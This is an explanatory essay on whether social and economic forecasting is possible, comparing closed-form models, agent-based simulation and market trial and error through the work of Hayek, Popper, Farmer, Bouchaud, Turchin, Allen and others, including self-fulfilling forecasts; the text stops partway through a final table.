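# Can Social and Economic Systems Be Predicted Mathematically, or Only Explored by Simulation and Evolution?

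## What the dispute is about

Social and economic forecasting is the attempt to predict how a market, a national economy or a whole society will change. Governments plan budgets around growth forecasts, central banks set interest rates partly on inflation forecasts, and a smaller group of researchers has tried to forecast riots, revolutions and the exhaustion of natural resources. People have long disagreed about how well such forecasting can work. Some hold that societies are too complex to predict with equations, and that we can only learn what one will do by simulating it on a computer or by letting people try things and seeing what survives. Others point to mathematical forecasts that came true. Much of the disagreement stems from feedback.

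### Feedback and adaptation

Feedback is a loop in which a system's output becomes an input that changes its later behaviour. Suppose a bank owns shares worth 100 million dollars, bought with 90 million of borrowed money and 10 million of its own, and its policy is to hold shares worth ten times its own money. If share prices fall by 5%, the shares are worth 95 million but the debt is still 90 million, so the bank has only 5 million of its own money left. Under its policy it can now hold only 50 million in shares, so it has to sell 45 million dollars' worth, nearly half of what it owns. One bank's sales have little effect, but if many investors have borrowed in the same way, their sales push prices down again and force further sales. This is a reinforcing loop, in which a change produces more of the same change. J. Doyne Farmer, a complexity scientist at Oxford, told the interview site Thought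 Economics that the spiral can produce "an enormous amplification from small little bits of noise".

A balancing loop works against the change that set it off. For example, an investor who buys assets that look cheap will buy more as prices drop, which slows the drop.

Farmer (2025), in *Quantitative agent-based models*, describes a small model with both loops. A bank borrows more when prices have been calm and less when they have been volatile, as international banking rules recommended before the 2008 crisis. A fund buys when the price is below its estimate of the asset's worth and sells when it is above. The price settles if the fund has most of the wealth. But if the bank is large enough, the price climbs for years, the calm leads the bank to borrow more, the market crashes, and the climb begins again, in a cycle of roughly ten years. The crashes happen even without bad news from outside.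 The switch from one behaviour to the other is sudden, so a slightly richer bank can turn a steady market into one that crashes repeatedly. Forecasting therefore requires knowing the relative strength of the two loops, sometimes rather exactly.

An airliner is very complicated and has feedback too, in its autopilot, but its parts cannot reflect on a flight and decide to behave differently next time. People can, which makes a society adaptive as well as complicated. In *Foundations of complexity economics*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (2021) describes people and firms who keep changing their strategies in response to "the outcome they mutually create". The bank in Farmer's model always follows the same rule, whereas real regulators rewrote their rules after 2008. In *Pluralistic Modeling of Complex Systems*, Helbing lists changeable rules among the features that distinguish societies from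 most physical systems, since the laws of physics, as far as anyone knows, do not change.

Adaptation does not always keep a system changing, though. Farmer recalls that he and his friends gave up noughts and crosses at the age of nine, once they had found that the second player can always force a draw. When everyone knows the best reply, nobody has a reason to change strategy, and the result is easy to forecast. Economists call this an equilibrium, and much of mainstream economics consists of assuming that one exists and calculating it. Chess players have never reached one. Farmer and his collaborators studied large numbers of invented games and found that players who learn in plausible ways fail to reach an equilibrium when a game is both complicated and competitive, as stock markets are.

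### Solving, running, forecasting, exploring

Researchers can use both mathematics and simulation, though the two are often set against each other. A book chapter co-written by the economist Russo calls the idea that simulations are less sound than mathematical models "nonsense", on the grounds that a simulation is a long but well-defined set of functions.

Closed-form models and simulations reach an answer in different ways. A closed-form model consists of equations that one can solve directly for a future state, without computing the steps in between. For example, 100 dollars in an account at 3% annual interest grows to 100 × 1.03ⁿ dollars after *n* years, which gives about 243 dollars after 30 years. But if the interest rate depends on how many savers withdrew their money last year, and withdrawals depend on the rate and on what the savers' neighbours did, there may well be no formula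 for the balance. One can instead run a simulation, which computes year 1, uses the result to compute year 2, and so on.

The same model can be solved with algebra in some cases and need simulation in others. Farmer's model of a bank and a fund has seven equations. If the price settles, algebra gives the equilibrium, but if it does not, the modeller has to run the equations forward to see what happens. Economists also use computers to solve equations that are too long to solve by hand, so using a computer does not by itself make something a simulation.

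The simulations at issue are mostly agent-based models, in which many separate households, firms or people follow rules and interact. In Farmer's recipe, the modeller chooses the agents and gives each a way of making decisions, writes the markets and other institutions into software, and then lets the agents interact as simulated time passes. The rules can describe everyday behaviour. In Farmer's example, house sellers ask about 5% more than similar houses have fetched, wait a month or so, cut the price by about 10%, and repeat the cut until the house sells or they give up. This rule takes only a few lines of code, but it fits badly into the equations of a mainstream model. *BeforeIT.jl* (Glielmo, Devetak and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agent-based models with central banks' usual tool, the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. A DSGE model gives households and firms well-defined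 goals, typically uses one average household to represent all households, and solves for the equilibrium.

People sometimes use simulation even when they can solve a model's equations. Axtell's *Why Agents?* (2000) describes this as the simplest of three uses of agent-based models. The simulation then just displays the result, or replaces a calculation with many random runs.

Whether a modeller solves a model mathematically or runs it as a simulation does not determine whether the results are used to predict or to explore. Meteorologists publish forecasts from huge simulations, and some economists write equations for a whole market without intending to calculate a number from them.

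There are also many possibilities between an exact forecast and no forecast, as Helbing's example of motorway traffic shows. Nobody can forecast the moment when flowing traffic will jam, because it depends on small random disturbances. The timing matters because the same stretch of road may take 2 minutes or 20. But traffic researchers can work out which states traffic can be in, when each can occur, and how likely a breakdown is at a given flow. They can also estimate the travel time if the road stays clear and if it jams. These two estimates are conditional forecasts, which hold only if a stated assumption holds. A point forecast, such as "growth of 1.5% next year", gives one value at one time. *Experiments, Prediction And Simulation*, a University of Leeds teaching page, states that simulations provide scenarios and that the word "prediction" very rarely fits them. That is a sensible warning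 to students but too sweeping as a general rule, because weather and traffic simulations are used to make predictions every day.

### Two senses of evolution

The word "evolution" causes similar trouble because it covers two processes. In the first, which happens in the world, firms try out products and towns try out rules, many of the attempts fail, and other people copy the ones that work. None of this requires a forecast. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek (1974) argued that the market regularly displaces other ways of organising an economy, unless governments suppress it, because it uses knowledge scattered among countless people. He wanted policymakers to stop shaping the economy as a craftsman shapes a product, and instead to provide the conditions for growth, as a gardener does.

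The other process runs inside a computer. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) starts from a table of what each of 64 industries buys from the others and adds about 2,000 simulated workers. Workers who see unmet demand start firms, and a firm whose wealth falls below zero goes bankrupt. After 20 to 25 simulated years, about 340 firms make up an economy that reproduces the table. Jaraiz then runs it for 12 more months and uses its growth as the forecast for the following year.

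That is selection, but under rules that Jaraiz wrote, and a set of a dozen runs takes one night on a desktop computer and produces a number. It is a simulation like any other. If it forecasts well, that counts in favour of simulation but has no bearing on Hayek's claim that real trial and error discovers things no planner could.

### Four positions

Hayek argued that in economics we can mostly predict only patterns, because nobody can collect all the particular facts that determine the details. A pattern prediction describes the kind of outcome and its general shape, but not particular values. Someone who watches a ball game for a few minutes can tell which game it is and what sorts of moves to expect, but not who will win. Hayek insisted that such predictions are scientific because they can turn out false. He thought algebra was the best way to describe a pattern whose numerical values nobody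 knows, but he objected when economists then tried to find those values.

Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, a physicist who chairs the investment firm Capital Fund Management, agrees about the numbers and puts simulation in the place of algebra. Agent-based models are, for Bouchaud, in *To make sense of complex systems, send in the agents*, "all-purpose scenario generators", and nobody should take their figures at face value. Bouchaud (2024), in *Navigating through Economic Complexity*, shows what he wants from them instead. His example is a toy economy called Mark-0, in which firms hire, fire and set prices by rules of thumb. It has about ten adjustable numbers, and two of them matter most: how fast firms hire compared with how fast they fire, and how much debt a firm can run up before it goes bankrupt. Depending on those two, the toy economy ends up in one of four conditions:

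- full employment with inflation
- collapse into mass unemployment with falling prices
- some lasting unemployment with little inflation
- high employment that sudden crises keep interrupting

Bouchaud wants this map, with its boundaries, before anyone tries to fit the model to data.

A scenario generator may rule nothing out. Helbing warns that a model with many variables can show virtually any behaviour if one picks the settings. Bouchaud replies that Mark-0's map is robust, because changing the other settings or the details of the rules moves the boundaries but leaves the same four conditions. I think this only partly answers the worry, because it leaves open whether real economies have the same map.

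Farmer wants numerical forecasts. In *Economics needs to treat the economy as a complex system* (2012), he held up meteorology as the example to follow, since forecasters there run large simulations, find out where they went wrong, and correct the science behind them. Bouchaud describes the method of Farmer's group as "educated extrapolation". The group uses as much detailed data as it can get to start the simulation close to the real state of the economy, then runs it for a short time. Bouchaud grants that this has given remarkable results a few months ahead, but he doubts longer runs, where he expects poorly known parameters to matter more and more. Farmer claims that agent-based models can match mainstream forecasts and writes that whether they can beat them "remains an open question". The two men disagree less than their slogans suggest, and mostly about how far ahead a simulation can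 be trusted.

The fourth position, held by Peter Turchin, is that compact equations can forecast some large-scale trends. Turchin trained as a biologist and now builds mathematical models of history, a field he calls cliodynamics. In *Psychohistory and Cliodynamics*, he writes that precise predictions of events decades ahead are "just science fiction", but he also feels "quite safe" predicting a peak of political violence in 2020, give or take a few years. The two statements are consistent if revolutions resemble earthquakes, in which pressure builds slowly enough to measure but the trigger may be impossible to foresee. *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) takes this comparison from earlier work. The model behind the forecast multiplies three measures of social strain and fits on a page.

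Hayek could have accepted much of this. Apart from its date, "more unrest around 2020" is close to a pattern prediction. The four positions differ mainly over what can be predicted, how precisely, and how far ahead, and only testing forecasts can settle that.

### Four questions for a tested forecast

When judging any forecast that has been checked against events, it helps to know whether it was stated beforehand, how precise it was, what baseline it beat, and who scored it.

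Stating a forecast beforehand matters because matching the past is easy. Farmer helped build a model of the housing market in Washington DC, and reports that the team could fit the data well when they adjusted the model to it. So they calibrated each part separately, which means they set its numbers to match known data. They used census figures for household budgets and estate agents' records for selling habits, without looking at the price history they hoped to reproduce. Then they ran the model from 1997 to 2010. This is the idea of an out-of-sample test, which checks a model against data that the modellers did not use to build or adjust it. The simulated bubble was recognisably the same as the real one, though it peaked too early and a little too high.

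Even so, everyone on the team knew there had been a bubble, and they fed the model the actual lending terms of each year. Jaraiz also knew the outcome. His model uses no figures from the forecast year, but he published his "forecasts" for 2011 to 2019 in 2026. A modeller who knows the answer can keep the design choices that lead to it without meaning to cheat. Tests on the past are still useful, and *Scientific prediction in historical sociology* (Turchin, Grinin and colleagues, 2006) defends predictions about events as remote as the Roman Empire's conversion to Christianity. Such tests are most convincing when the modeller has not yet seen the evidence.

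Precision matters because vague forecasts are easy to get right. A forecast that unrest will rise, with no amount given, has roughly an even chance of being right by luck, which is much higher than the chance for a forecast that growth will be between 1.4% and 1.6%.

A baseline is a simple rival forecast, such as "same growth as usual", that a model must beat to show skill. Two imaginary countries have each averaged 2% growth a year for decades. An economist's model forecasts five years of growth for each country, while the baseline forecasts 2% every year. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives the average miss in percentage points.

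| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady country, actual growth | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 | |
| Model | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.30 |
| Baseline | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.12 |
| Volatile country, actual growth | 2.0 | 2.0 | −4.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | |
| Model | 1.0 | 3.0 | −3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Baseline | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.80 |

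An error figure is almost meaningless without a baseline to compare it with. The forecast that missed by 0.3 points was worse than using no model at all, while the one that missed by a full point, in the volatile country, came from a model that predicted a slump and a recovery. Economists often use a slightly more sophisticated baseline, the AR(1) model, which forecasts the next value from the latest one. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024) tests its simulation against an AR(1) model. For Turchin's forecast, the natural baseline is that the existing trend continues. Unrest in the major Western countries had been declining before 2010, so that baseline predicted further decline, the opposite of his forecast.

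Turchin made the 2010 forecast, and he and Korotayev judged it accurate. Their verdict may be right, but whoever scores a forecast decides which events count and how near a miss can be, and it is better if the forecaster doesn't make those decisions. Outside checks are scarce. A 2026 review, *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, covers 35 works that mainly concern the theory behind Turchin's forecast. Two of them set out to test it, and one of those is by Turchin and Korotayev.

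## Arguments from missing knowledge and from novelty

Two arguments are meant to show, without testing any forecasts, that some forecasts about a society cannot succeed. The argument from missing knowledge, whose main version is Hayek's, is that the facts that decide the outcome exist but nobody can collect them all. The argument from novelty, whose best-known version is the philosopher Karl Popper's, is that some of the deciding facts do not exist yet, because people still have to learn or invent something.

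### Facts that nobody can gather

Hayek's argument has four steps:

1. Prices and wages depend on particular facts that only the people in a market know, such as what a factory could use in place of a scarce material.
2. No observer can gather all of these facts.
3. Statistics about the people cannot replace the facts, because the outcome also depends on who deals with whom.
4. An observer can therefore make only pattern predictions about prices and wages.

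Hayek's example of the price of tin, from his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, illustrates the first two steps. Conversable Economist's *Hayek on Decentralized Information in Markets* (2025) returns to it. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises and manufacturers around the world use less. Most of them don't know what happened, and they don't need to, because the higher price is reason enough to economise. But someone who wanted to forecast the new price would have to know about the mine or the new use, and what each manufacturer could switch to.

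The obstacle to calculating prices is getting the data, not solving the equations. Since the nineteenth century, economists have described a market as a set of simultaneous equations that could be solved for every price if all the numbers were known. Vilfredo Pareto, a founder of this approach, counted the equations for a market with only 100 people and 700 goods. There are 70,000 unknown quantities (how much of each good each person ends up with) and 699 unknown prices (each good's price in units of the last one), which makes 70,699 unknowns and as many equations. A modern computer can handle that many. However, someone must first find out how much each person would buy at prices that person may never have seen, and Pareto called it "absurd" to suppose that anyone could. Hayek agreed, and granted that if anyone did have the facts, computers would make the rest easy.

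Hayek's argument therefore counts against simulation as much as against equations. An agent-based model of the tin market requires information about what each manufacturer would do, just as Pareto's equations do, and letting the agents interact step by step does not supply that information.

Hayek thought such a theory can still provide an "explanation of the principle", an account of how a certain kind of outcome comes about, without the details of any one case. In *The theory of complex phenomena*, Hayek (1964) gave Darwin's theory of evolution as the best illustration. It explains how species come to suit their surroundings, but biologists can't use it to predict which species will appear next. The theory still rules some things out. Hayek wrote that we would regard it as refuted if horses began to give birth to foals with wings.

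His main economic example was unemployment. In the Nobel lecture he argued that people lose their jobs when demand moves from some goods to others while workers stay where they were, and when unions, monopolies or governments keep wages and prices from adjusting. He could describe the conditions under which everyone who wanted work would find it, but not the wages at which this would happen. He said that a general rise in wages that caused no unemployment, with a constant supply of money, would prove him wrong.

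Hayek used this theory to forecast that substantial unemployment would return as soon as inflation stopped accelerating. American inflation fell steeply in the early 1980s, and unemployment reached 10.8% in late 1982. The forecast came true, although he gave no amount or date. But the economists he was attacking would also have expected heavy job losses once the central bank had raised interest rates so far, so the forecast does little to show that Hayek's explanation was better than theirs. Pattern predictions often have this weakness, because rival theories can predict the same pattern.

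In the lecture, Hayek treated the facts as harder to get than the theory. Scheall, in *Lesser degrees of explanation*, calls the lack of facts the data problem and adds a theory problem, which is that the model may leave out something that matters. In that case, even complete data would not give the right answer. Hayek himself had made a similar complaint in the early 1930s, when he objected that John Maynard Keynes's *Treatise on Money* had no theory of capital. Keynes replied that a perfected theory would include one, but that his own theory was good enough for his purposes.

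*Lesser Degrees of Explanation* arranges predictions on a scale from 0 to 1. A prediction that excludes every outcome but one scores 1 and requires both a complete theory and complete data. A complete theory with no data gives a pattern prediction, which falls between 0 and 1. If the theory also lacks some variables, it describes only part of the pattern. Scheall concludes that nobody can determine by reasoning alone whether a complete theory without data predicts more than an incomplete theory with plenty of data, since a few important facts may matter more than many minor ones.

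That conclusion weakens the case against numerical forecasts. Turchin's model of unrest uses three measures of strain and leaves out nearly everything else about a society. It is badly incomplete by Hayek's standards, but it could still forecast well if those three measures are the important ones.

### Whether totals need the same facts

The third step of Hayek's argument matters most here, because physicists often predict totals without knowing the parts. For example, they can work out the pressure of a gas from the average speed of its molecules, without tracking each one. Hayek borrowed a distinction from the mathematician Warren Weaver to explain why economists cannot do the same. In "unorganized complexity", such as the gas, we need to know only how common each property is among the parts. In "organized complexity", the result also depends on how the parts are connected.

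If each of 10,000 shoppers buys a loaf of bread on half of all days, the best forecast of a day's sales is 5,000 loaves. The typical error in that forecast (the standard deviation) depends on how the shoppers decide.

| How the shoppers decide | Forecast | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 5,000 | 50 |
| 100 groups of 100, and each group copies one member | 5,000 | 500 |
| Everyone copies the same person | 5,000 | 5,000 |

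A survey of individual shoppers would find in all three cases that each buys bread half the time. But when everyone copies the same person, sales are either zero or 10,000, so the forecast of 5,000 is always wrong. Hayek is therefore right that statistics about individuals can leave out something essential.

But a forecaster of total sales needs to know only roughly how much shoppers copy each other, not each shopper's reasons. In the middle case the forecast typically misses by 10% of sales, and a baker might well find a forecast that accurate useful. Hayek wrote that without full information about each element we cannot derive "specific predictions about individual events". A planner who wants to set the price of every good needs such predictions, but someone forecasting national output wants a single total. We have to measure in each case whether the links between people make that total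 unpredictable.

### Knowledge that does not exist yet

Popper set out his argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. "Historicism" was his name for the view that history follows laws from which one can predict its next stage, and Marxism was his chief target. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post, reproduces the five steps, which run roughly as follows:

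1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for predicting history.
5. Therefore historicists are attempting something impossible.

Most of the dispute is about step 2. Popper defended it briefly by arguing that we cannot know today what we shall only find out tomorrow. Anyone who could have explained in 1957 how the internet would work would already have had that knowledge, so it would not have been a future discovery.

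Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only by definition. A teacher could tell a class before an exam, "You won't know some of the answers, because nobody can know the answers they don't know." The reason is correct, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, Popper's definition of future knowledge doesn't show that anything is left to discover. The article grants that something almost certainly is, since past generations failed to anticipate so much. The objection therefore undermines Popper's claim to have a logical proof, but leaves his conclusion quite plausible. The article also mentions, but does not rely on, the reply that people can foresee an invention in outline, as some did at the start of the twentieth century when they predicted television without knowing how to build one.

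Popper accepted that his remark about tomorrow's knowledge was not a proof, and he developed a separate proof about any scientific predictor, human or machine, that tries to work out its own future results. To learn what it will conclude next Friday, the predictor has to work through everything that leads to that conclusion, including the calculation it is now doing. Popper argued that it can finish only when it is too late for the answer to count as a prediction. He extended the argument to groups of predictors, and so to whole societies. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing Popper's *The Open Universe* in the *London Review of Books*, thought it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future.

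Even if the proof works, it rules out less than step 3 suggests. For example, mathematicians can safely predict that their successors will still accept Pythagoras's theorem. Popper himself wrote that his argument is compatible with predicting "that certain developments will take place under certain conditions", and that it refutes historical predictions only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome. McDonough, who argues that Popper did refute "scientific" historicism of the Marxist kind, says the basic idea is that an unforeseen advance *might* upset any prediction about human development. That is true, but forecasts that might fail can still be right more often than their baseline.

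The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman makes a stronger claim. He argues that no procedure could list all the uses of a screwdriver, because each use depends on what else is around. One can turn a screw with it, open a tin of paint, wedge a door, or tie it to a stick and spear a fish. If he is right, we do not know which use people will find next, and we cannot even give each possible use a probability, as we can with the six faces of a die, because we cannot list them. Kauffman calls whatever people could make in one step from what already exists the "adjacent possible". *Creative Evolution in Economics* applies this idea to the economy and treats people as creators of new possibilities, whereas economists have traditionally described people as adapting to changes that come from outside.

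For a modeller, such novelty can make a model out of date. Allen (2014) points out in *Evolution* that every model begins with a list of the types of thing it contains. A model of music sales built in 1990 might have variables for records, cassettes and compact discs. In Allen's terms, such models can "run" but not "evolve", so this one would never produce streaming, however many years it simulated.

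Allen, who trained as a physicist, describes how modellers get from a changing world to a definite forecast by adding assumptions. They decide what belongs to the system and sort its contents into types. If they then assume that no new types will appear, they can calculate how likely each possible future is. That calculation is hard, so many modellers also assume that everything happens at its average rate, which leaves a single path into the future. Some go further and work out only where that path ends, for example at an equilibrium. Each assumption makes the forecast clearer but adds another way for it to be wrong. Allen wants modellers to ask how long their assumptions will hold and to compare their forecasts with events, because a growing gap is a sign that the system has changed.

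The physicist Joseph McCauley argues in *The new science of complexity* that people could discover the laws of physics only because some things stay the same. A ball rolls down a slope the same way in Pisa as in Houston, and on Monday as on Friday. In economies and societies, McCauley claims, nothing important stays even approximately constant, so there are no laws to find. He concludes that models of how these systems change over time cannot capture even their rough statistics. He is equally critical of simulation, and calls simulated societies "artificial and brainless".

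McCauley also gives a mathematical reason not to trust a model just because it matches the data. He considers a rule that takes a number between 0 and 1 and doubles it if it is below one half. Otherwise, the rule subtracts the number from 1 and doubles the result. If you start from 2/3 and apply the rule repeatedly, you get 2/3 forever. If you start from 2/5, you alternate between 4/5 and 2/5. With a suitable starting number, the results can form any histogram you like. A histogram that matches the real one is therefore very weak evidence that a modeller has found the real rule. This is a further reason to insist on out-of-sample tests.

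### What novelty makes unpredictable

McCauley's main premise is too strong. A bank's assets always equal its liabilities plus its equity, whatever people invent. Everyone who will be 40 in ten years is 30 now, which helps to forecast the size of the workforce. More importantly, a forecaster needs only a regularity that lasts as long as the forecast period, not a law that holds everywhere and forever. McCauley admits that fitting curves to past data may work over very short periods if nothing significant changes. He treats this as trivial, but many official growth forecasts cover only the next year or two.

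Kauffman's point about lists is harder to answer, but it applies more to what new things will be than to how often they appear. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found a way to estimate the chance of meeting something new without knowing what it will be. Suppose an analyst sorts 1,000 recent patents by the combination of technologies each uses, and 60 of the combinations occur only once. The chance that the next patent uses a combination missing from the sample is then about 60 in 1,000, or 6%. The analyst doesn't need a list of the missing combinations. The estimate assumes that future patents will arise in much the same way as past ones, and Allen would reasonably ask how long that will remain true.

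Rates and totals can therefore be predictable even when particular inventions are not. The cost of some technologies has fallen fairly regularly for decades, though nobody could have named each improvement in advance. This is most likely when progress consists of many small, separate steps, because disappointments and unexpected gains then roughly cancel out, as with the shoppers who decide alone. If half of a decade's gain comes from one invention, the total depends on whether and when that invention arrives, and averaging does not make it predictable.

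Most of next year's output will come from firms, machines and products that exist today, so new inventions can change the total only slightly. Over fifty years they can change most of it. Popper, Kauffman and Allen give good reasons to expect forecasts to get worse the further ahead they are made, but their arguments don't show how far ahead forecasting stops working, which has to be worked out from the record of actual forecasts.

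### Trial and error as a search

If nobody can calculate what will work, the alternative is trial and error. Hayek described market competition this way in his 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, comparing it to sports matches and exams, which would be pointless if we already knew who would do best. Trial and error needs variation (firms try different things), selection (customers buy from some firms and not others) and retention (the surviving firms continue what worked, and others copy them).

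Allen's simulated market is an example of this procedure. Up to 18 firms each choose the quality and price of their product and sell to three groups of customers, who differ in how much they care about price. No firm can calculate the best choice, because its profit depends on what the other firms do. A firm that exceeds its credit limit goes bankrupt, and a new one takes its place with fresh credit and a different strategy.

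Allen gave the firms three ways of choosing a strategy. Six "learners" tested small changes in price or quality and moved in whichever direction raised profits. Six "imitators" moved towards whatever the most profitable firm was doing. Six "Darwinists" picked a strategy by intuition and stuck to it. In ten runs with different random events, the learners did best on average, followed by the Darwinists and then the imitators. The imitators tended to arrive late and then had to compete with both the original firm and one another. The groups' results overlapped, so knowing them could improve a manager's odds but not guarantee success.

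Nobody in this market needs to understand it as a whole. Firms that cannot see each other's plans still arrive at combinations of price and quality that customers will pay for. Similarly, each manufacturer that uses tin looks for its own substitute, and the price coordinates their decisions. *Evolutionary drive*, an earlier account of the same approach, describes this search as a continuing process in which people keep creating new variety while selection removes some of it. A strategy that succeeds this year may fail next year, once competitors have responded.

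The search still involves some foresight. When Allen was building the model, he found that firms could never launch a product if they expanded only when they were making a profit. Every new product starts with a loss, so somebody has to spend money on a guess about the future. The learners also look ahead a little when they test which small change would increase profit, and they beat the firms that never revised their first guess. Real entrepreneurs and investors make forecasts all the time. A market still depends on prediction, but it lets many people back different predictions with their own or borrowed money.

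Most of the harm comes from wrong guesses. Allen cites the high rate of bankruptcy among real firms as evidence that founders and investors are "quite often completely wrong". When firms fail, workers lose their jobs and lenders lose their money. Searching by small steps can also miss a much better option further off if everything in between is worse. Selection works best when one firm can fail without bringing down the rest. When many banks have borrowed in the same way, as in the spiral of forced sales, they can all fail together before anyone has learnt which policy was bad.

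Allen's experiment is also limited, because his firms vary only things that he put into the model, such as price and quality. By his own distinction, the market runs but does not evolve. The experiment shows how trial and error can find a good combination that nobody could calculate, but it doesn't show anyone inventing a kind of product that the model didn't include. Anyone who wants to simulate that kind of invention first has to overcome Kauffman's objection.

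It is also hard to tell how well a real market has searched for facts because, as Hayek admitted, we cannot measure how many competition missed if we do not know which ones it could have uncovered. He claimed only that societies that rely on competition have, on the whole, achieved their aims better than others. We can test this pattern prediction by comparing countries, but we cannot use it to forecast how a particular country will do next year.

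Trial and error gives no forecast because its results become known only after people have acted. It can show that one design sells better than another under current conditions, but people's reaction to that discovery then changes the conditions. Futures markets come closest to an exception, because traders can agree today on a price for tin to be delivered in three months, and others can read that price as a forecast. But the price still depends on the traders' own predictions about mines, factories and demand.

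## Forecasts that change their own outcome

Hayek's and Popper's arguments apply even to a forecast that nobody reads. Publishing a forecast creates a further problem, because people may act on it and change the outcome. By contrast, the sociologist Merton (1948) pointed out in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

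Merton's main illustration is an invented bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but like any bank it cannot repay all its depositors at once. When a rumour spreads that it is insolvent, worried depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue worries others, and within two days the bank has failed. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In a footnote he named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", which most writers now call self-defeating. If a radio station warns that a road will be jammed at five o'clock and enough drivers avoid it, the road stays clear. Some forecasters hope to be wrong in this way, as when they warn of an avoidable disaster.

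Both kinds of forecast are hard to judge by their outcomes. Whoever started the rumour about Merton's bank could cite the collapse as proof of being right, and the radio station looks incompetent even though its warning was useful. Palacio-Vera (2023) concludes more generally in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that events can confirm a false theory and refute a correct one.

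Whether a forecast fulfilled itself depends on what would have happened if people had believed something else. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, includes this comparison in the definition. He also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand the cause and think their belief merely reflected the facts. Driving on the left in Britain is therefore not a self-fulfilling prophecy, since drivers know they do it only because everyone else does.

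Researchers can sometimes test directly whether a forecast changes its own outcome. For example, they can tell a teacher that randomly chosen pupils have unusual potential, then compare those pupils' results with their classmates' at the end of the year. Nobody can do the same with a national banking system. Economic historians instead check whether a bank's earlier accounts or an outside shock could have predicted its failure. If not, panic becomes a plausible explanation, though the historians may have missed another cause.

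### A forecast that allows for its own effect

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this problem makes correct economic forecasts impossible in general. The formal reply came in 1954, in two papers described in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023). Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon wrote about elections. All three argued that a forecaster can, in principle, allow for the public's reaction before publishing.

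The outcome *p* depends on the published forecast *P* through some reaction rule *R*, so that *p* = *R*(*P*). A public forecast is correct when *R*(*P*) = *P*. Mathematicians call such a value of *P* a fixed point of *R*.

Suppose a candidate would get 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some supporters stay at home when victory looks safe, so the candidate loses 0.2 points for each point by which the published figure exceeds 50%. For forecasts above 50%, the reaction rule is

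*R*(*P*) = 55 − 0.2(*P* − 50).

A pollster who publishes 55% will be wrong, because the candidate then gets 54%. Publishing 54% would also be wrong, because fewer supporters would stay at home and the candidate would get 54.2%. A forecast is correct if the candidate's share equals the published figure, so *R*(*P*) = *P*. This gives 1.2*P* = 65, so *P* is about 54.17%.

Such a forecast also exists for any other reaction rule *R* that is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. A vote share must lie between 0 and 100%, so the outcome cannot be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%. As the forecast rises from 0 to 100%, the outcome minus the forecast therefore starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. Because this difference changes without jumping, it must be exactly zero for some forecast. The 1954 papers used a more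 general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties in forecasting social events are those a forecaster would face even without publishing the forecast. That is a good answer to Morgenstern's claim of impossibility, but as Palacio-Vera points out, the forecaster must still know the whole reaction rule, including how far people will believe the forecast. If the candidate's supporters react only half as strongly, the correct figure is about 54.55% instead of 54.17%. Hayek's question of how anyone could collect the necessary facts therefore also applies to facts about how people react to forecasts.

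The facts hardly matter in this example, because a typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. Real voters may also react differently. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, describes two opposite reactions. In a bandwagon effect, voters move towards the party that is ahead, and in an underdog effect they move towards a party that is behind. Researchers disagree about how strong either effect is.

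A strong bandwagon effect would create a different difficulty, because several forecasts could be correct. Suppose that for each point the forecast is above or below 50%, a candidate's share of the vote moves 1.5 points from 50% in the same direction, but that loyal voters keep the share between 35% and 65%. Forecasts of 35%, 50% and 65% would then each come true, so the pollster's choice among them would decide the election.

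Another objection to Simon's proof is that it treats votes as a continuous quantity, although people cast whole votes. If one member of a committee of three always votes yes, another always votes no, and the third always votes against whichever side the forecast favours, a forecast of two to one for yes produces two to one for no. The reverse forecast fails in the same way, so no correct forecast exists. In a large electorate whose members react at different points, rounding to whole votes makes little difference. The objection is serious only when many people change their minds at the same point.

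### When the correct forecast is hard to reach

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that the 1954 papers left open how to find a correct forecast, even when one is known to exist. A natural method is to publish a forecast, see what happens, and publish that outcome as the next forecast. In the election example, the forecasts quickly approach the correct value, running 55, 54, 54.2, 54.16 and so on.

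Farm prices can behave differently. If farmers expect a high price they plant more, and the large harvest then brings the price down. Suppose the reaction rule is

*p* = 10 − 1.5(*P* − 10).

A forecast of 10 is correct. But if a forecaster starts at 11 and then publishes each outcome as the next forecast, the errors grow. This result depends on how strongly farmers react, as the following forecasts show.

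| Fall in price for each 1-unit rise in the forecast | 1st forecast | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
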